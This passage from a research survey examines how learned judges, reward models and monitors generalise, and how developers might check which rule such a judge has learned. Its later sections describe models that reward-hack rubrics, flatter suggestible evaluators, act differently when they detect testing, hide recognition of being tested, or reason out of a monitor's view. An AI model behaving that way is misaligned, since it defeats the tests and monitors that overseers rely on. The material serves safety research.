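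The penalty would not work on that training set. If the preferred response is always longer, the classifier can predict "longer" every time without using the activations. Its two averages are then equal, and the penalty is zero regardless of which rule the judge has learned. The method needs some pairs in which the longer response is worse, so it can make better use of these counterexamples but can't replace them. A developer who removes one proxy also has to check for bias substitution, where the policy exploits a related feature instead.

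### Written principles and reasons

Developers can also state the intended rule in words. They might give a language model marking criteria and ask it to explain its reasoning before it gives a score. The instruction "Judge whether the answer is true, and ignore its length" separates the two rules in the example without any new labels, provided the model understands and follows it.

Zhou and colleagues report results for four judges built from the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B. One had written instructions but no preference training. The other three were reward models trained on preferences from GPT-4o, and two of these also used a written critique of each response.

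| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy part | RM-Bench, hard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 57.3% | 69.6% | 34.3% |
| Ordinary reward model | 70.3% | 91.9% | 13.6% |
| Reward model that writes its own critique | 64.2% | 87.1% | 18.9% |
| Reward model given GPT-4o's critique | 75.4% | 91.0% | 25.1% |

Preference training made the judge more accurate overall but also much more dependent on style. In the easy part of RM-Bench, the right response is the more elaborate one, so a preference for elaborate responses raises accuracy there and lowers it in the hard part. The judge with written instructions had the smallest accuracy gap between the two parts.

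Critiques helped only when a capable model wrote them. Zhou and colleagues ran four versions of this comparison, with each of two teacher models and with or without existing labels. In every version, the teacher's critiques raised accuracy on RewardBench by five to eight points, while the small judge's own critiques lowered it by two to six. A critique can draw the judge's attention to the right feature, but a weak model's critique may add more errors than it removes.

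Larger judges with written instructions did better on the hard part. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored 52.1%, and a Llama model with 70 billion scored 54.1%. JudgeLRM, a seven-billion-parameter judge that other researchers trained to reason before scoring, reached 54.8%. These scores are only slightly better than guessing, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

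Lie detection provides some evidence about unfamiliar cases. The prompted Qwen model outperformed the fine-tuned detectors of Hopkins and colleagues, but it was also much larger, so the comparison doesn't show how much the written instructions helped. EleutherAI's judge, which answered the question itself before checking each claim, did much better than a judge with a simple prompt. This suggests that a fixed sequence of reasoning steps can help with lies the judge was not trained on.

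Instructions don't fully determine how a model will interpret them, which is a practical version of Kripke's problem. Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how much a response "agrees with or flatters the user". If a user correctly says that 7 + 5 is 12 and the response confirms it, the response agrees without flattering. One model might rate it 1 and another 8, and the difference would come from their earlier training. The developers could add a sentence about this case, but they can't anticipate every case, and the model's inductive bias determines how it rates the ones they miss.

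A rubric has an advantage over a set of weights because people can read it, argue about it and correct it. They can also read the judge's reasoning, but that reasoning may not be the real basis for the verdict, as with the models that chose starred answers. A policy can also exploit a rubric, as happened in the training run on medical questions.

### Describing the evaluator during training

Developers can also tell a model in writing how reliable its training data is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests this approach on models that write responses, not on models that judge them.

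In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on political articles written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each prompt included a label naming the viewpoint. They then tested the model with the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training. It was even-handed on 64.8% of test pairs, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with randomly assigned labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented only part of the loss of even-handedness caused by training on partisan data. A Claude model graded the results and a related Claude model wrote the training articles, so the grader may have favoured writing that was familiar to it.

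The second experiment used reinforcement learning on one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and the model had to say whether it was right. When the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of s for agreeing, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time, it described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% without the descriptions. Results varied sharply between the nine training runs because six learned to use the description and three did not.

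In the arithmetic experiment, honesty already earned more than agreement whenever s was below 1. A model could therefore pass the test by behaving as the least suggestible evaluator in training wanted, so the test can't show whether the model had formed an idea of an ideal evaluator. The political test is stronger evidence of generalisation because all four viewpoints in training were partisan, though the model still had to use its existing understanding of "unbiased" to interpret the new label. A developer could describe labellers to a reward model in the same way, but these experiments did not test that.

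### Using people's assumptions instead of the network's

The most ambitious proposal is to let people, rather than the network, decide how the training examples extend to unfamiliar cases. Paul Christiano introduced this idea as "learning the prior", where a prior is a set of beliefs, held before seeing the data, about which rules are plausible. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version, using photographs of dogs as an example.

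Developers have photographs labelled by breed, and every husky in them is standing on snow. They want to label a second collection, in which some huskies are on grass. The people available to label it know what dogs are but can't name the breeds. A network trained on the first collection might learn that huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves, or it might learn to label any picture with many white pixels in its lower half as a husky. Both rules fit the first collection, but a person who had never heard of huskies would still find the rule about the dog far more plausible.

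Imitative generalisation therefore searches for written instructions, z, that people find plausible and that help them label the first collection correctly. The best instructions maximise

log Prior(z) + the sum of log P(label | photo, z),

where Prior(z) is how plausible people find the instructions, and P(label | photo, z) is the probability they give to the correct label when they look at a photo and assume that the instructions are true.

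Suppose there are 100 photos and two descriptions of a husky, one about the dog and one about white pixels. With either description, people give each correct label a probability of 0.9, so the log probabilities sum to 100 × log 0.9, or −10.5. If people give the dog description a prior probability of one in 1,000 and the white-pixel description one in a billion, adding the log priors brings the totals to −17.4 and −31.3, so the dog description scores higher.

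The procedure has four steps:

1. People rate the plausibility of various instructions and use them to label photos from the first collection. Developers train networks to predict both kinds of judgment, because the search needs far more judgments than people could give.
2. A search finds the instructions with the highest total.
3. During the search, people keep judging the new instructions it produces, and developers retrain the networks on their answers.
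4. People use the best instructions to label a random sample of the second collection, and developers train a final network on those labels.

Someone who reads that a husky looks like a wolf will label a husky on grass correctly, so the final network trains on huskies on grass as well as on snow. The photos it then labels come from the same source as its training examples, so the guarantees of learning theory apply. People have already generalised from snow to grass, and the network only has to imitate them.

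For a learned judge, the first collection would be cases that people can label, and the second would be cases too hard for them to label. The instructions would contain the knowledge that people lack. The aim is to avoid learning the human simulator, which predicts what people would conclude without that knowledge.

The human prior protects against a proxy only while the proxy fits about as well as the intended rule. White pixels are easy to check, so people given instructions about them might assign each correct label a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.9 for people given the description of the dog. Each photo would then add 0.095 to the white-pixel instructions' advantage in fit, and after about 145 photos those instructions would overtake the description of the dog. Longer instructions that describe the dog and add that these photos were all taken on snow could avoid this, but only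 if the search found them.

The final network can still make rare mistakes. If it gives a disastrous answer once in a million cases, a sample of 10,000 will probably not include one. If developers use the network to train a policy, the policy's outputs may soon differ from the sample that people labelled.

Barnes describes imitative generalisation as more a research proposal than an algorithm, and several of its steps have no known solution. Searching through long texts is difficult because gradient descent does not apply directly to words. One suggestion is to train a model to imitate how people propose instructions. The search also selects for whatever the network in step 1 overrates, just as training a policy against a reward model does, so the retraining in step 3 has to correct these errors as the search finds them.

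Text also may not be able to hold everything a network learns. Barnes gives the example of a blind person labelling photos pixel by pixel from written instructions, which would be enormous and almost impossible to follow. Written knowledge about how proteins fold may be just as hard for anyone to use.

Barnes therefore considers replacing the text with a neural network whose parts have written labels, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". A person could then rely on the ear detector without knowing how it works. But a snow detector labelled "husky detector" would do equally well on the first collection. To reject it, people would have to notice that it responds without any contribution from the ears, tail or coat. Nobody knows whether people could understand a large network well enough to notice this.

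Even when the instructions are readable, people may struggle to judge how plausible a long list of connected claims is. Barnes hopes that AI assistants could help them, for example by debating the claims or breaking them into smaller ones. The quality of the human prior would then depend partly on whether the assistants' help was honest.

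## How can anyone check which rule a judge has learned?

Developers still have to find out which rule a judge learned, however they try to shape its bias. They can't do this by measuring its accuracy on familiar cases, because all the rules they are worried about score well on those. They can test the judge on a kind of case they kept out of training, compare it with other judges that fit the same data, or look at its internal workings. If they remain unsure, they can have the judge pass unfamiliar cases to people.

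### Withholding a category

A developer with examples of 12 kinds of lie can train a monitor on 11 and test it on the twelfth. If the monitor makes no errors on 300 random examples of the twelfth kind, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate on that kind is below 1%. Hopkins and colleagues ran a larger version of this test, withholding half of their lie types.

Those 300 examples are evidence about only one kind of lie. Suppose a monitor passes tests on 12 kinds withheld from training, and the kinds it is later used on come at random from the same pool. A monitor that fails on 22% of all kinds would still pass 12 such tests about one time in 20. The monitor will fail more often if developers train a policy against it, because the policy will move towards the kinds of lie the monitor misses.

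In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained classifiers to recognise tumours in microscope images from one group of hospitals, then tested them on two sets of images from other hospitals. An ordinary classifier scored 84.9% on the first set and 68.4% on the second. When they trained a range of classifiers on the same training images, the best one for the first set was usually not the best for the second.

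Labelling a small part of the second set would have exposed the problem, because accuracy on 1% of it (fewer than 1,000 images) predicted accuracy on the whole set almost perfectly. Developers should therefore label some of the cases the judge will face in use, if anyone can label them. A test can cover every possible case only when the range of cases is very narrow, as in exhaustive token search, which covers every one-token answer.

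### Building judges that disagree

Comparing several copies of a judge can reveal cases that the training data does not settle. Changing the random seed may not produce much variety, so Teney and colleagues train the models to differ from one another.

Their method uses each model's input gradient, a list of how much the output changes when each input number changes slightly. In the truth-and-length example, a judge that relies only on truth has the gradient (1, 0), and one that relies only on length has (0, 1). The researchers train all the models together and add a penalty equal to

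cos²(angle between the two models' gradients)

for each pair of models and each training example. The penalty is 0 for these two judges, because their gradients are perpendicular. It would be 1 for two judges that both relied only on truth, and 0.5 if one relied on truth and the other on both features equally.

With this penalty alone, image models can satisfy the requirement by each relying on a different single pixel. The method therefore adds another penalty for sensitivity to changes that are rare in natural images, and it uses unlabelled images to estimate which changes are rare.

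Teney and colleagues tested the method on images made of four tiles, each showing one of two kinds of object. During training, any one tile was enough to give the right label. They then tested each model on images where only one tile was informative, to see which tile it used. The table compares an ordinary model with the best of eight models trained to differ from one another. The last column shows the accuracy of a model trained directly on images where only that tile was informative.

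| Informative tile | Ordinary model | Best of eight | Trained for that tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 50.0% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | about 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 50.0% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

The ordinary model had learned only the handwritten digit, much like the networks Shah and colleagues tested. The method produced a model for each of the other tiles, but it could not identify which tile the developers cared about, so someone had to choose the best model for each test using labels or other knowledge.

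Teney and colleagues also propose a way to measure how many rules fit the data. Their "degree of underspecification" is the share of all possible models, by volume, in the largest group of models that have low error on the training and validation data but make different predictions on unfamiliar cases. Formally, any two models in the group must disagree on nearly every unfamiliar case, which is too strict for yes-or-no verdicts because at least two of any three models must agree on each case. In practice, the researchers suggest counting how many models can satisfy the penalties and still fit the data.

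Agreement between judges is much weaker evidence than disagreement. On the tumour images, the researchers kept a pretrained network fixed and retrained only its final classifier. Different random seeds gave almost the same accuracy, so a developer might have concluded that the data allowed only one rule. But when the researchers trained 12 classifiers on the same features with the penalties, one scored 81.6% on the second set of hospitals, compared with 68.4% without the penalties. The ordinary classifiers had agreed because they shared a bias, as the members of reward model ensembles sometimes did.

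Even judges trained to differ can all make the same mistake if none of them can detect the feature that matters. If the labels contain systematic mistakes, searching only among the judges that best fit the labels could also exclude the intended rule.

### Passing unfamiliar cases to people

A judge that could recognise inputs unlike its training data could abstain on them and refer them to a person. This is hard to achieve because the judge would have to learn to recognise such inputs without any examples of them.

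*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when out-of-distribution detection can be learned, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the answer. In both papers, detection is learnable if one algorithm, given enough data, can get as close as we like to the best available detector for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

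Detecting inputs from a new source is not learnable if that source can overlap with the training source without restriction. Suppose the reply "Thanks, that worked" is common in both a monitor's training data and a new source of conversations. No detector can accept everything from the training source and reject everything from the new one, because this reply appears in both. The best compromise depends on how common the reply is in each source, and the training data contains no information about the new source.

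Even when the old and new sources don't overlap, a detector may be unable to learn to tell them apart. If the new source can contain any input absent from the old one, a detector built from an ordinary fully connected network can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. It could then memorise every familiar input and reject everything else. This is impractical for conversations, because the monitor would have to see nearly every familiar conversation first.

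Fang and colleagues also give a more hopeful result for developers who can narrow the possible training sources to a finite number. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each training source, a single rule is nearly the best at both handling familiar inputs and rejecting every unfamiliar source that might accompany them. This condition can hold for images that differ clearly in both subject and style. They conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

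*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard called non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount of data needed vary with the situation instead of requiring one amount to be enough in every situation. This is encouraging, but a developer who doesn't know the situation may not know whether there is enough data.

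Deciding what counts as unfamiliar also requires a bias. In the truth-and-length example, a short true answer is a new combination of two familiar features. A detector that checked length and truth separately would find nothing unusual and would pass the answer to the judge.

Even an imperfect detector can be useful. Suppose a judge errs on 2% of 9,000 familiar cases and 40% of 1,000 unfamiliar ones. If it never abstains, it makes 180 + 400 = 580 errors. The table shows two settings for a detector, assuming that people correctly judge every case they receive.

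| Setting | Unfamiliar cases sent to people | Familiar cases sent to people | Total sent | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 580 |
| Moderate | 800 | 450 | 1,250 | 251 |
| Cautious | 950 | 1,800 | 2,750 | 164 |

At the moderate setting, people review about four cases for each error they prevent. Moving to the cautious setting requires another 1,500 reviews and prevents only 87 more errors, or about 17 reviews per error. If the unfamiliar cases are also hard for people, and they get 40% of the ones they receive wrong, the moderate setting leaves 571 errors, almost as many as with no abstention.

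*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic uses, in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after it responds and gives it a priority score for human review. With false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations, the monitor caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. At these rates, if one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms, so about one flag in 14 would be correct.

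The 78% figure excludes misuse that both monitors missed, because the stronger classifier supplied the labels. But in use, the new monitor found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, which is a good reason to run monitors of different designs together.

### A theorem about passing tests

Could a large enough set of behavioural tests make the other checks unnecessary? Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that tests cannot verify a language model's alignment under three assumptions:

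- Evaluators observe only a finite set of interactions.
- A model's behaviour can depend on a signal that is correlated with being tested, such as the style of a prompt.
- Two models, one aligned and one not, behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere.

If two models behave identically in the tests, they produce every possible test record with the same probability, so no method that uses only the record can tell them apart. The same is true of two judges that behave identically in the tests, even if one uses the intended rule and the other a proxy.

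The theorem follows almost entirely from the last assumption, which already includes the claim that the tests don't distinguish between the models. The proof would also work for models that ignore the testing signal, so it adds little to the earlier counting result. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result rather than a universal impossibility, and relates it to older work on underdetermination in statistics and philosophy.

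The more useful addition is a limit on how much behaviour can change between testing and real use. Let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is being tested, measured with natural logarithms. If testing and real use are equally likely, then

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2I),

where the difference is the total variation distance between the model's actions in the two settings. At I = 0.005, behaviour can differ by at most 0.1. If the model can always tell which setting it is in, I is 0.69 and the limit is above 1, so it rules nothing out. This gives developers a reason to make tests closely resemble real use. But to keep the difference below one in a million, I would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹³, which no realistic test could guarantee.

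A simulation by Santos-Grueiro shows that tests can miss a large difference between two agents. Both were designed to cross a grid with deadly lava. One always avoided the lava, while the other took a risky shortcut when there were few guardrails. The test layouts always had guardrails, and both agents failed in about 0.01% of test runs. When half the layouts had no guardrails, the careful agent failed in 0.02% of runs and the other in 48%.

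Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to output one label when its instructions mentioned evaluation and another when they mentioned deployment. It chose the correct label every time with the original instructions but only 15.9% of the time with reworded ones, so its choice depended heavily on exact wording. Santos-Grueiro deliberately built in the behaviour in both examples, so they show that it is possible, but not that ordinary training produces it.

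### Looking inside the judge

Two judges that agree on every test may still compute their verdicts differently. For a linear judge, the difference is easy to see. When the developers in the truth-and-length example multiplied length by 3, the trained judge had the score

truth + 9 × length − 5.

Anyone who reads these weights can see that length dominates, without testing a short true answer. Developers can also change one feature inside the judge and see how the verdict changes. The long true answer from the training set scores 5. If they set length to 0 and leave truth at 1, the score falls to −4. If they set truth to 0 and leave length at 1, the score is 4, so the judge still approves. This test reveals the proxy using an example that people have already labelled, so it could help when nobody can write or label a case that separates the rules.

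The activations in a real reward model or probe are unlabelled, so researchers have to propose which ones represent truth and which represent length, change them, and check whether the output changes as predicted. Even if one explanation passes this test, others might too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) asks whether such explanations are unique, and points out that a common version of the test assumes that different features occupy separate activations. In real networks features may overlap, so trying to change only length might also change the judge's representation of truth.

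Another approach is to translate activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One describes an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. Such hidden recognition could make test results misleading. AI agents with access to the descriptions also did better than baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

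The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful description. In principle, the two models could learn a code in which "the user seems polite" stands for something else and still reconstruct the activation well. The descriptions did become more informative with training, and the researchers checked their main findings with independent methods. Without such checks, a developer would be relying on another model whose training data fit more than one rule.

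Companies are nevertheless starting to use these tools. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from explaining networks completely to safety work that could help within 18 months. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

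The question is urgent partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes monitors that read only text less dependable. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that monitoring techniques are often new and that the limits of many are poorly understood.

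### Estimating behaviour without running samples

Some failures are too rare for tests to find. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) suggests estimating how likely such failures are by reasoning about how a system works instead of sampling its behaviour.

The starting point is how mathematicians make educated guesses. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. To estimate how often x and x + 2 are both prime, we can treat the two events as independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives 1/(ln N)². We can then revise the estimate when we notice a connection. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

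Sometimes a connection changes the answer completely. The same method would initially predict infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues want a general procedure that makes sensible estimates from the arguments available and revises them as new arguments appear. Their main open problem was whether any such procedure accepts good arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

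Suppose a disaster involving a learned judge requires two faults to occur together, each with a probability of one in 10,000. If the faults are independent, the chance of disaster is one in 100 million. If the same unusual input causes both, the chance could be as high as one in 10,000. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the developers understand the connection between the faults.

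*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes how the approach might apply to neural networks. One network produces outputs, another checks them for catastrophic behaviour, and an explanation of how both work would be used to estimate the probability that the checker raises an alarm. If the checker were itself a learned judge, even a perfect estimate would give the probability that it flags a catastrophe, not the probability that one happens.

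The method now works in a simple setting. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a basic neural network without running any inputs through it. They start with statistics of the inputs, such as averages and correlations, and work out how each layer changes them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this beat sampling across a very wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer events, which is what a search for rare disasters would need.

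These networks had random weights, and their inputs followed a bell curve. A reward model takes text as input, and training has given its weights structure that an estimate would have to take into account. The method also becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues have shown that reasoning can beat sampling for untrained networks, but nobody has yet shown this for a working judge.
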